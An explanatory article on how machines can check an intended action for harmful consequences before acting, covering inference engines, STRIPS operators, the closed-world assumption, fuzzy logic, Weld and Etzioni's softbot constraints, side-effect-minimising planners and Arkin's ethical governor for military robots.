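# Checking a machine's intended action for harmful consequences with inference engines and fuzzy logic

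## How a machine can reason about an action before taking it

A machine can predict the consequences of an action before taking it, and hold back or do something else if its designers or users would not want the result. Researchers have proposed such checks for software assistants, for military and care robots, and recently for programs in which a language model operates other software. They usually start from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. To follow such a rule, a machine must be able to predict consequences. One long-standing method is formal logic, sometimes extended with fuzzy logic to handle vague conditions.

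An intended action is one the machine has selected or proposed but not yet carried out. An undesired consequence is an outcome that designers or users have marked as one the machine should not cause. An action checker is any component that examines an intended action before execution and can block or replace it.

### Facts, rules and two directions of reasoning

Take a cleaning robot in a workshop. It is about to wipe a table with a flammable solvent. A flame is burning on the table and a person is standing beside it. Nobody has given the robot an instruction about solvents and flames. It does have a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and rules about its situation, and an inference engine, which is the program that applies the rules to the facts to derive new statements. The knowledge base might look like this:

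```
solvent_flammable
flame_lit
person_near

vapour       if  apply_solvent and solvent_flammable
table_clean  if  apply_solvent
fire         if  vapour and flame_lit
injury       if  floor_wet and person_near
injury       if  fire and person_near
```

Each rule has one conclusion and one or more conditions, all of which must hold. Logicians call facts and rules of this form definite clauses. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, part of an online artificial intelligence textbook at artint.info, describes the two standard ways of reasoning with them. The program processes names such as `injury`, which appears as the conclusion of two rules, only as labels. Only the people who wrote the rules or read the output connect `injury` with burned skin.

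In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts and applies rules until they produce no new facts. To test the intended action, the checker adds `apply_solvent` to the facts as a supposition. The conditions of the rule for `vapour` are now all met, so the engine adds `vapour` to the facts. It also adds `table_clean`, the intended result. From `vapour` and `flame_lit` it infers `fire`, and from `fire` and `person_near` it infers `injury`. No other rule adds anything, so the engine stops. Since `injury` is on the list of undesired consequences, the checker has grounds to stop the robot. It can also run the engine again without the supposition. This time the engine infers neither `fire` nor `injury`, which shows that the injury results from applying the solvent and not from something already wrong in the room.

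Backward chaining runs the other way. The engine starts from `injury` and asks whether anything in the knowledge base could establish it. It tries the wet-floor rule first, finds no fact or rule that yields `floor_wet`, and gives that route up. Then it tries the other rule for `injury`, and replaces each goal in turn with the conditions that would produce it:

```
injury
fire, person_near
vapour, flame_lit, person_near
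apply_solvent, solvent_flammable, flame_lit, person_near
(nothing left to prove)
```

Everything in the fourth line is either a fact or the supposed action, so nothing is left on the list and the answer is yes. The engine never used the rule about the clean table.

The two methods can prove the same conclusions from a knowledge base but differ in how much computation they need. Forward chaining uses each rule at most once, so its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the knowledge base, but it derives many facts irrelevant to the question. Backward chaining visits only the rules that bear on the question, but it may prove the same thing several times and may never finish. Suppose the designers add two reasonable rules, that a fire sets the curtain alight and that a burning curtain causes a fire. A backward search for `fire` can then go to the curtain, back to the fire, and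 so on forever. artint.info gives a five-clause knowledge base with the same defect, on which forward chaining halts normally and a naive backward search does not. The designers must therefore either detect such cycles or decide in advance what a robot already holding a bottle does when the check runs out of time.

An inference procedure is sound if everything it derives follows from the knowledge base, and complete if it derives everything that follows. Forward chaining on definite clauses is both. A complete procedure finds every harm that the stored facts and rules imply, but it misses any harm they leave out.

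### What an action changes

The rules above treat the action as one more fact. This is enough for a single step, but it cannot represent change over time because definite clauses only add conclusions. If the robot put out the flame, `flame_lit` would have to be removed.

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, dealt with this in the design of a planning program for a robot that moves about and pushes boxes. The program holds a world model, a set of logical statements about where things are, and it describes each action by a name, preconditions and effects. Pushing a box from one place to another, for example, has the precondition that box and robot are both at the starting place. The effects take the form of two lists. When the robot moves, the delete list removes the statement of its old position and the add list supplies the new one. In this notation, two actions of the cleaning robot could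 read:

```
apply_solvent
  preconditions:  robot_at_table, holding_solvent
  adds:           table_clean, vapour
  deletes:        table_dirty

put_out_flame
  preconditions:  robot_at_table, flame_lit
  deletes:        flame_lit
```

Such an entry contains effect rules, which describe what changes when the machine performs an action under given conditions. The engine applies the ordinary rules for fire and injury, unchanged, to the resulting model.

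Preconditions specify when an action is possible, but they are easily mistaken for safety conditions. The preconditions for pouring solvent can all hold beside a flame, and the danger appears only in what follows from the action's effects. A designer could add "no flame nearby" to the preconditions of `apply_solvent`, but that protects against one harm from one action, and somebody would have to think of every other pairing as well. If the machine derives consequences instead, a single rule about vapour and flames covers every action that releases vapour.

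Nilsson and Fikes also distinguish applying an operator (their word for the description of an action) to a model from executing the routine that moves the robot. A safeguard depends on this distinction, because applying the operator only takes computing time, whereas executing the routine could destroy a workshop. They separate two kinds of search that an earlier system had merged: searching through possible world models for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and searching for a proof inside a single model. A planner needs both. A checker that receives one intended action has the easier job, since it can apply one operator and look for a proof of harm in the resulting model. If it finds one, it can try again with `put_out_flame` before the intended action. The new model lacks `flame_lit`, so the checker can no longer prove that a fire would follow.

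Everything that an operator does not list stays as it was. This convention solves part of the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. The delete list covers statements that have become false or merely uncertain, and the program may sometimes delete more than it needs to so that the new model stays consistent. These extra deletions can make a harm check miss a possible injury. For example, an operator for sounding an alarm might delete `person_near` because the person may have walked away. The engine can then no longer derive `injury`, although the person may not have moved.

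### "Harm not derived" and "harmless"

The robot has a reason to stop if the engine derives an injury, but failure to derive one shows only that an injury does not follow from the stored facts and rules. More generally, according to artint.info, the answer "no" to a query does not mean that the statement is false, only that the knowledge provided is not enough to determine whether it is true.

The failure may occur because the camera missed the flame, because nobody wrote a rule about breathing solvent vapour in a closed room, or because the designers chose a model too coarse to represent the harm. The textbook's running example, a model of household wiring, reasonably leaves out voltage because the reasoning about switches and lights would be the same at 12 volts as at 120. But voltage matters most when the question is whether touching the wire would hurt someone, and inference cannot recover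 it from the model.

Many programs nevertheless treat "not proved" as "false". Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this the closed-world assumption and contrasted it with the open-world assumption, under which an unproved statement is unknown. His example of a sensible use is an airline's database. If it has no entry for a flight between Vancouver and Toulouse, one can rightly conclude that no such flight exists. But Reiter noted that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain". An airline comes close to having that knowledge because it decides which flights exist, but nobody has such complete knowledge of injuries.

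A second part of the same textbook, artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, makes the hidden premise visible. Under the closed-world assumption the several rules for a conclusion turn from "if" into "if and only if". For the cleaning robot this gives:

```
injury  if and only if  (floor_wet and person_near) or (fire and person_near)
```

The claim is plainly false, because people also get hurt by fumes, broken glass and falling shelves. But a checker relies on it if it treats every injury it can't prove as one that won't happen.

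Assuming that a hazard is absent unless the knowledge base contains it is still useful, because otherwise somebody would have to list every absent hazard, and the list has no end. Designers therefore write defaults, such as "the flame is out unless the knowledge base contains `flame_lit`". Conclusions that rest on a default are provisional, and one reading from a heat sensor can overturn them. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. Definite clauses without such defaults are monotonic, meaning that further facts never cancel a conclusion. If an injury can be derived from these clauses, it can still be derived after any facts are added, but if it can't be derived yet, the next fact may change that.

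Reiter found another problem with the closed-world assumption. Suppose the robot's knowledge base records that at least one of two unlabelled bottles is flammable, but not which. The engine cannot prove that bottle A is flammable, so under the assumption it infers that A is not, and it infers the same about bottle B. Together these conclusions contradict the knowledge base. Reiter proved that this contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database of Horn clauses, a class that includes definite clauses. However, definite clauses cannot express "A or B", so an engine limited to them avoids the contradiction but cannot record the warning that at least one bottle is flammable.

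A derived harm can also be wrong. Soundness guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the recorded facts. If the flame went out an hour ago and nobody updated `flame_lit`, the robot will stop unnecessarily. But a person can check the derivation's premises one by one and find the outdated one, while a failed search leaves nothing comparable to check.

### Conditions that hold to a degree

So far every condition has been either true or false, such as whether the person is near or vapour is present. Real descriptions are rarely so clear-cut. If "near" means within two metres, moving a flame from 1.99 to 2.01 metres away means it no longer counts as near, which changes the verdict on the action.

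Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, proposed a way to avoid the jump. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not, whereas a fuzzy set gives each thing a membership degree, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how fully it satisfies the description. Zadeh later described such a set informally as a class with "unsharp boundaries". For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", he gave 5 a degree of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2, 100 a degree of 0.95 and 500 a degree of 1. He called such an assignment precise but subjective. A membership degree is not a probability, and the difference matters a good deal in arguments about the method.

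The curve that assigns the degrees is called the membership function. IEEE's *Fuzzy sets* lists triangles, trapezoids (with a flat top where membership is full) and bell-shaped Gaussian curves among the common choices. For the cleaning robot, "near the flame" might have degree 1 up to one metre, then fall in a straight line to 0 at three metres. At 1.8 metres, the degree is (3 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.6.

Compound descriptions need operators, and Zadeh's are simple:

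- A and B has the smaller of the two degrees.
- A or B has the larger.
- Not A has one minus the degree of A.

If "near" is true to degree 0.6 and "strong vapour" to degree 0.7, then "near and strong vapour" is true to degree 0.6, "near or strong vapour" to 0.7, and "not near" to 0.4. When all degrees are 0 or 1, the operators give the same results as ordinary logic, which is therefore a special case of fuzzy logic.

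These are the usual operators, but there are others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes a family of functions for "and", including one that multiplies the two degrees and one that adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. For the flame and the vapour, the first gives 0.42 and the second gives 0.3. With the same room, sensors and rules, a checker that blocks actions at 0.5 or above would stop the robot under the minimum but let it pour under either alternative. The encyclopedia also distinguishes mathematical fuzzy logic, which studies these systems as logics with proofs and theorems, from the looser engineering use of the term for efficient methods that tolerate imprecision. Machine controllers belong to the engineering side.

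A typical fuzzy controller works in three stages. Fuzzification turns measurements, such as 1.8 metres, into membership degrees, such as 0.6 for "near". Rule evaluation then applies fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions and conclusions can hold to a degree. It uses the operators to combine the degrees of each rule's conditions and assigns the result to the conclusion, so "if the flame is near and the vapour is strong, the danger is high" gives "high danger" a degree of 0.6. Usually several rules apply at once, each to its own degree. Defuzzification turns their combined output into one number the machine can act on.

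That last stage suits actions that come in amounts, such as how much solvent to use or how fast to move. It works less well for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to pour, because the designers have to put a cut-off back in, and the jump returns later in the calculation. Zadeh mentioned a softer arrangement with two thresholds, in which a thing belongs to the set above the higher one, does not belong below the lower one, and has an indeterminate status in between. A checker could ask a person about cases in the middle band, though somebody would still have to choose both thresholds.

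### Three questions for a checker

An action checker has to determine what an action will cause, how bad that would be, and what the machine should do about it. A method that does one of these well may be no help with the others.

The inference engine predicts an action's consequences by applying effect rules. Fuzzy membership degrees can refine a prediction, but they cannot replace a missing rule. If the knowledge base contains nothing about fumes, the machine will not predict that the person is about to breathe them, however precisely it defines "near the flame".

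The label `injury` covers both a blister and a death, and chaining through the rules does not rank them by severity. People have to supply that ranking, as a constraint (a formal statement of what the machine must not do or bring about), an order of priority among harms, or a membership function for "serious". Fuzzy sets suit this task because harm comes in degrees. But the membership function encodes a judgement that somebody made beforehand, and the arithmetic that follows does not improve that judgement.

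Even when the prediction is correct and the severity is agreed, the robot still has to choose a response. It could refuse, put out the flame first, fetch soapy water, or ask the person to step back. Each alternative action has its own effects, so the checker has to examine it too. Refusing also has to be checked, but the methods described above handle it poorly. In a STRIPS-style model, the world changes only when the program applies an operator, so nothing changes while the robot stands still. If the solvent has already spilled and is spreading towards the flame, the engine can derive the harm of waiting only if the designers have also written rules for what happens when the robot does nothing.

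## A planner that refuses to delete unsaved files

In the early 1990s, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington worked on a "softbot", a software robot that operated a UNIX computer for its user. The user stated a goal, and a planning program searched a library of action descriptions for a series of commands that would achieve it. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) saw the greatest danger in this ability to plan. A planner may guarantee that its plan reaches the goal, but usually many plans do, and they differ in their side effects, meaning consequences that are neither the goal nor a means to it. Told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, the softbot could meet this goal by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of scientific papers, for instance) without first copying them to tape.

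Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, proposed two kinds of constraint against such plans, `dont-disturb` and `restore`. The planner checks them while it builds the plan.

### Two constraints, above and below the user's goal

`dont-disturb` is for conditions so hazardous that the agent must never cause them, whatever the user asks. If deleting valuable files is the only way to free disk space, the agent has to turn the request down. For the files, the constraint reads:

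```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file) )
```

The letter `f` stands for any file name, and the condition is that the file is either on tape or still on the disk. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every name that met this condition before the plan began, the condition still holds after each step.

The agent is therefore responsible only for violations that it adds. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a constraint keeps files belonging to a user called Gore protected from reading. If one of these files is already readable when the agent receives its order, the agent need not protect it, but it may not make any of the others readable.

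This wording also avoids a problem with ordinary constraints, which require a condition to be true over some period. Those constraints can contradict each other, and no program can decide in every case whether they do. `dont-disturb` constraints never conflict, because an agent can satisfy them all by changing nothing. Weld and Etzioni even allow `dont-disturb(P(x) and not P(x))`, which would be impossible to satisfy as an ordinary requirement. They read it as an order not to change `P` for any `x`. This reading works if the planner tests `P(x)` and `not P(x)` separately. If it tests them together, the condition is never true at the start, so their definition would forbid nothing. Even though `dont-disturb` constraints never conflict, a long enough list of them could leave the agent with nothing it may do.

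`restore` is weaker because it applies only to the state of the world when the plan ends. The agent may change things along the way as long as it changes them back. Under `restore(compressed(f))`, a softbot looking for an old message may decompress mail files but must compress them again afterwards. If `restore` conflicts with the user's order, the agent follows the order.

To produce a tidy plan, the planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal without considering tidiness. It then adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan has disturbed. If it runs out of ways to achieve one of these, it drops that goal and tries the next. This procedure can leave an avoidable mess, because when two actions both achieve the user's goal and only one makes a mess that can't be cleaned up, the planner may choose that one before it considers tidiness. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem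 in the cases they examined, and they thought this was because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible.

The formal definition is stricter than the procedure. Both allow a condition to be left unrestored if the goal itself implies the change, as an order to unpack a file would, but the procedure also allows it when cleaning up turns out to be impossible.

### Testing the deletion of paper.tex

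The planner works backwards, looking first for an action that would free disk space, then for actions that make that one possible, and so on. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with every `dont-disturb` constraint and works out when the effect would violate the constraint, which may be never, always, or only under a specific condition.

Suppose the intended action is `rm paper.tex`, the UNIX command that deletes the file. The constraint can be satisfied in two ways, and the deletion removes one of them, so everything depends on the other:

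```
constraint:   written.to.tape(paper.tex) or isa(paper.tex, file)
effect:       not isa(paper.tex, file)
violated if:  not written.to.tape(paper.tex)
```

Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses to a threat of this kind.

The planner can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start. If the softbot created a scratch file after the user gave the order, deleting it only returns the disk to its earlier state. This does not help with `paper.tex`, which existed before the order.

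The planner can *confront* the threat if the action does harm only in certain circumstances, by making sure that they are absent when the action runs. For example, if a clean-up script deletes files only while a setting called `purge` is on, the planner can switch the setting off first. This doesn't work for `rm`, which always deletes.

The planner can *evade* the threat by making the returned condition false. Here the condition is "not written to tape", so `paper.tex` has to be on tape after the deletion. Since `rm` does not write to the tape, the file has to be there beforehand. The planner adopts this as a new subgoal and adds an archiving command before the deletion.

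Otherwise it must refuse the action and look for another way to free the space, such as deleting a file already on tape. It turns down the user's request only if every other way fails.

The planner can archive `paper.tex` before deleting it or refuse to delete it, but if the tape drive is broken, it can only refuse. A checker that could only block actions couldn't add the archiving step. This planner can repair the plan because the test returns the exact condition under which harm occurs, and the planner can then plan to make that condition false.

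However, the constraint checks only the conditions it mentions. Renaming `paper.tex` violates it because the old name no longer belongs to a file, even though no text is lost. Emptying the file but keeping its name does not violate it, because an empty file is still a file. A year-old copy on tape satisfies `written.to.tape` as well as one made this morning.

### The cost of a check

One test takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of separate statements in the action's effects and *c* is the number in the constraint, written as a list of either-or clauses. The deletion has one effect and the tape constraint has two statements, so the product is 2. With twenty effects and fifty statements, the product would be 1,000, which is still trivial for a computer.

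Each response adds computation time. Refusing takes constant time, confronting takes time proportional to the length of the condition that triggers the harm, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state. Evading takes as long as working out what must be true before the action. If part of an action is still unspecified, as in "delete some file", the test may return a condition that is stricter than necessary. Any plan the planner produces is still safe, but it may fail to find a safe plan when one exists. Weld and Etzioni believed that fixing this would take exponential time in the worst case.

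They found it harder to estimate how many plans the planner has to try. Refusals cut off branches of the search, which may speed it up, but they may also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever. So although the test takes little computation, it doesn't limit how long the user may wait for an answer.

Their case against the alternatives rested on computation. A utility function, which ranks states of the world by how good they are, would let the agent weigh a lost file against a full disk. But the planner would then have to find the best plan rather than any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. They also considered having the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action is harmless before taking it. They called this elegant but computationally intractable. A third idea was to build agents that react without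 planning and to engineer their reactions to be safe, but somebody would have to redo that engineering for every goal and for every user with a different notion of harm.

The comparison slightly favors their method, since it sets the computation needed for one test against that needed for a whole search. Still, the tests add little to the work of an ordinary planner. But the agent cannot make trade-offs. The tape constraint forbids losing a shopping list as strictly as losing a thesis, even if the computer will crash unless something is deleted.

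### Assumptions that a real computer breaks

The safety guarantee holds only if the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, its actions have fully predictable effects, nobody else changes anything, and each action description lists every change the action causes. Most of these conditions did not hold in the softbot's own environment.

Etzioni and Weld wrote that the softbot's knowledge of people on the internet was bound to be "radically incomplete", so it could not make the closed-world assumption. If it knew of one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, it ran a command to list all the others before sending anyone a confidential memo. But the safety check assumes the records are complete. Some gaps do little damage. If the records omit a tape copy of `paper.tex`, for example, the planner makes a second one. The damage is worse if the softbot deletes a whole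 folder and its records don't show that `thesis.tex` is inside. The planner detects no threat because, according to those records, there was no such file to lose.

The assumption that actions have predictable effects is just as doubtful. The archiving command may fail because the tape is full, and a planner that assumes success may run `rm` without checking the tape. Even if the copy succeeds, the user may add three pages to `paper.tex` before the deletion, leaving an outdated version on the tape.

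The last assumption is that the people who write the action descriptions include indirect effects. Weld and Etzioni excluded general rules from the agent's model, so their planner cannot infer these effects the way the workshop robot inferred fire from vapour. If a book includes `paper.tex` as a chapter, deleting the file makes the book impossible to print, and the planner will not detect this unless the description of `rm` lists it.

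Etzioni and Weld described the softbot as fully implemented but called its safety ideas "preliminary and as yet unimplemented", so it is unknown how often the check would have saved a file or blocked a harmless command.

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) is a direct reply that drops the assumption of predictable effects. Pynadath and Tambe used Markov decision processes, in which an action can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities, and added four types of safety constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour. They proved their algorithm correct and reported results from a real deployment. The algorithm computes optimal behaviour within the constraints, so it again requires searching for the best course of action, which Weld and Etzioni had wanted to avoid.

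### What the authors left open

Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to formalise harm, and they ended by listing what their constraints could not do. Neither constraint limits how much an agent consumes of the resources it is allowed to use, such as eggs for an omelette. They suggested a third constraint, `min-consume`, for an agent that should use as little as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may again mean examining every plan.

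Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction. To address this, they considered having each constraint name whose actions it covers. With `self`, the constraint covers only the agent's own actions. With `Sam`, the agent also tries to stop Sam from deleting unsaved files, and with `everyone`, it tries to stop anyone from doing so. They doubted this would work. The agent does not know what Sam is trying to achieve, so it might tidy away things he is still using. It might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

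They left others questions such as how an agent could handle trade-offs without computationally demanding decision theory. They considered the most important question to be how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

### Constraints in later planners

Later planners kept the hard constraint but usually not the exemption for existing violations. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. If such a condition is already true when the agent gets its order, no plan qualifies, whereas `dont-disturb` would let the agent proceed. Their planner looks further ahead, though, because it learns during the search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than simply discarding states in which the condition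 was true.

Planning researchers now commonly write such constraints in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. One constraint in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) forbids placing any block on top of a fragile one. In *SLoSa* (2026), a small language model writes a robot's plan, and a separate program checks the constraints only once it has a complete, executable plan. Weld and Etzioni's planner tests each action before adding it, so it can revise the plan earlier. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds a danger value to the description of the world and requires that value to be no higher than a set maximum at the end of the plan. This permits a limited amount of danger, but somebody has to decide how much each action adds.

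### Harms that nobody listed

All these methods need a person to think of the harm first. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) tries to remove that need. It counts any change that isn't part of the goal as a side effect, even if the change was a means to the goal, which the usual sense of the term excludes. Its simplest planner looks for the plan with the fewest such changes. This is close to putting a `restore` constraint on every statement in the model.

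Minimising change gives the wrong answer for the disk. Deleting `paper.tex` changes one statement, that it is a file. Archiving it before deleting it changes two statements, because a copy is now also on tape. If those are the only two plans, a planner that minimises change deletes the file without a backup.

Klassen and colleagues noted that counting changes does not separate harmful ones from harmless ones, so they proposed counting the goals that a plan puts out of reach for whoever acts next. In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. The standard planner caused 17 side effects and blocked all three animal goals. The planner that minimised changes cut the side effects to 13 but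 still blocked all three goals. The planner that protected the animals' goals blocked only one of them. In another test problem, minimising changes reduced the side effects from six to two but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open.

This measure can also be applied to the disk example. If reading `paper.tex` is one of the user's possible later goals, and the model includes a command for retrieving files from tape, then archiving the file keeps that goal achievable, while deleting it without archiving does not. Somebody still has to list the possible later goals, though this may be easier than listing harms.

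The approach is also slow, much as Weld and Etzioni had feared optimisation would be. All three methods that Klassen and colleagues tested took at least ten times as long as standard planning. For the truck, planning time rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds when the planner protected the animals' goals. In a storage problem, adding irrelevant duplicates to triple the number of objects raised the planning time for the fewest-changes method from 7 to about 164 seconds, and preparing the problem took another 50 seconds.

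*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of changes a plan makes with its action cost. In its example, a truck can deliver two packages using either of two plans with the same number of actions. One leaves the truck at a new location and changes six statements, while the other returns it to its starting point and changes four. Designers set the weight of a change relative to an action. This allows trade-offs that `dont-disturb` rules out, but a plan with a low enough action cost can then be chosen however much it disrupts.

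Counting changes and protecting goals don't help with a harm that the model cannot express, such as a broken vase in a model with no statement about vases. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expected people to leave such harms out of their goals more often as planners come to use models learned from data. Someone who builds a model by hand has to think about the vase at some point, but someone who receives a finished model may not know what it contains, or may expect the machine to use common sense. They discuss offering the user several different plans. The user might then reject one that would break the vase, even though the planner cannot represent what is wrong with it, but may not always have time to compare plans.

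## A logic check between a military robot's decision and its weapon

Weld and Etzioni put their constraints inside the planner, which could still change the plan when a check failed. Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology instead put theirs between a robot's finished decision and the hardware that would carry it out. They called this component an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the governor is generally credited as the first working program of its kind.

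Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. In the design, the robot's ordinary control program proposes an action. If the action involves lethal force, the governor checks it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that determine when force is allowed on a particular mission. The governor then allows the action or suppresses it. When it suppresses an action, it reports the constraint responsible to the robot's planner and the human operator. The governor depends so little on the rest of the robot that designers could also attach it to a machine that reacts without planning.

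### From sensor data to true-or-false statements

The governor cannot apply a legal rule directly to a camera image, so it first turns sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into logical assertions, for example that the target is near a medical facility. It stores these assertions in a shared memory called a blackboard and recomputes them each time the control program proposes an action.

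The design assumes that the robot's perceptual system labels every relevant object with a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty value. Users set a threshold for each class before each mission. If the threshold for "combatant" is 0.9 and the robot recognises a figure as a combatant with a certainty of 0.88, it may not treat the figure as a target, but it can try to get a better view. At 0.92 it may go on to the legal checks, and the logic then treats the figure exactly as it would at a certainty of 1.

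This number, unlike a fuzzy membership degree, represents uncertainty about whether the robot has identified the figure correctly. The threshold is only as reliable as the certainty value. If the perceptual system misidentifies a farmer but reports a certainty of 0.97, that value easily exceeds the threshold.

### Prohibitions first, then obligations

The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, and changing them requires special permission from two people. Short-term memory holds the prohibitions and obligations that apply to the current mission. Each constraint has a type, an origin, a switch that makes it active or inactive, a classification, a short and a long description for human readers, and a logical form for the program. The prohibition that protects cultural landmarks looks like this, with the descriptions and classification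 left out:

```
type:          prohibition
origin:        laws of war
active:        yes
logical form:  TargetDiscriminated and
               TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

`TargetDiscriminated` means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. When the control program proposes an action, the governor fetches all active constraints and passes them to an interpreter written in Lisp. The interpreter looks up each condition on the blackboard and works out whether the whole expression is true. If the target is near a cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark, both conditions hold, so the prohibition applies and the governor suppresses the action.

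If F1 to Fm are the active prohibitions and O1 to On the active obligations, an action passes this stage only under the following condition:

```
(not F1 and not F2 and ... and not Fm)
and (O1 or O2 or ... or On)
```

The logic check allows a lethal action only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule requires it. This is stricter than most legal systems, which allow whatever they do not forbid.

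A missing fact has opposite effects on obligations and prohibitions. If the robot fails to detect something that an obligation depends on, the obligation stays false and the action stays blocked. But if its cameras and maps miss the cemetery, which the law protects, the assertion about the landmark never reaches the blackboard. Under the closed-world assumption, the prohibition then presumably comes out false and gives the governor no grounds to block the action.

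The interpreter uses simple logic that only computes whether ordinary statements are true, and "prohibition" and "obligation" are labels on the constraints. Deontic logic is a specialised alternative for reasoning about what is forbidden, required or allowed. In 2012, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argued in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that they did not need it because the laws of war are fairly clear about which actions are forbidden or required. They thought it would suit healthcare better.

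### The step that predicts consequences

So far the governor has not predicted anything. The landmark prohibition describes where the target is now, and it contains no effect rule from which the interpreter could derive that a building will collapse. Closeness to the building is used in place of that prediction, just as "no flame nearby" would have been for the workshop robot.

The collateral damage estimator runs only after an action has passed both sets of constraints. It searches through the available ways of carrying out the action, estimates the building damage and casualties for each, and rechecks the prohibitions against the predicted damage. An action that passed the first check can still fail here if, for example, every way of carrying it out would damage a hospital.

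The estimator compares the lowest damage it finds with a limit that depends on the target's military importance. A person assigns this importance, as Arkin told Weng in *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017). The prototype's scale ran from 1, where no collateral damage was acceptable, to 5, where even high damage was. These limits and the figures used to calculate damage were hypothetical. The search starts with the most effective means and tries a less effective one only if the damage is too great, so it can stop at an acceptable option even when a less damaging one exists. The published algorithm has no step for what bystanders might do in the meantime, which later robots tried to predict by simulation.

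One stage enforces prohibitions regardless of military importance, while the other, the estimator, weighs expected deaths against the value of the target. The governor can therefore make trade-offs, unlike Weld and Etzioni's planner, but only because somebody has filled in the table of acceptable damage.

Arkin and colleagues added another component, the ethical adaptor, for cases in which the prediction turns out wrong. After an attack, the robot estimates the damage that actually occurred and compares it with the earlier prediction. If the damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set amount, the adaptor increases a variable called guilt, by an amount calculated as follows:

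```
guilt added = a × (β − θ)
```

Here β is a weighted sum of the casualties and of any harm beyond the permitted level, θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and *a* is a number from 0 to 1 that is lower for more important missions. If β − θ is 40, for example, the robot adds 30 to its guilt value when *a* is 0.75 but only 10 when *a* is 0.25, so the same harm adds less guilt on a more important mission. As guilt accumulates, the robot loses access to its more destructive options and eventually to all of them. The guilt value cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides it.

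In a simulated test, the robot predicted no civilian harm, but ground forces then reported two dead noncombatants, and the robot detected serious damage to a civilian building. The adaptor then raised the guilt value, which limits what the robot can do next but does not correct the faulty estimate.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises ethical governors for judging single actions or short plans rather than behaviour over time. It proposes keeping a running total of deviations from acceptable behaviour, which it also calls guilt. The criticism applies to the governor on its own, but the adaptor already kept a total of this kind.

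### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a simulation program for robots. A simulated unmanned aircraft patrolled an area where it was authorised to attack certain enemy forces. For the demonstration, the developers set its control program to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the robot aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral. They were inside the zone where the mission allowed force, and the aircraft had identified them with enough certainty. The control program proposed an attack, but the cemetery triggered the landmark prohibition. The governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

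The result was more troubling in another scenario, where an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. At first, no prohibition applied, and the robot had an obligation to engage enemy convoys. The estimator rejected an option that would have damaged the hospital and kept searching until it found one that spared both buildings. This option still put the people in the taxi at risk of death, but the governor approved it because the limits for that target allowed a small amount of collateral damage.

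These scenarios showed that the program could apply its rules in the intended order, block an action, and choose among different ways of carrying one out. They did not test whether a robot could tell soldiers from mourners because, as Dennis and Fisher point out, the case studies assumed accurate recognition and supplied the relevant information from the start. The damage estimates were invented, so the scenarios also could not show whether they were realistic.

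Arkin told Weng that the prototype was meant to prove the concept, not for use in the field. In his 2007 report on the wider architecture, he called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (conclusion reproduced in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

### The dispute over recognition

The main objection to the governor concerns the facts it receives. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, argued that robot weapons could neither distinguish combatants from noncombatants nor ensure a proportionate response. In a later article, Sharkey added that cameras and other sensors might detect a person but reveal little else about them. If so, the governor could approve an attack on a civilian even if its logic were flawless. A false fact entered by an operator would cause the same kind of error.

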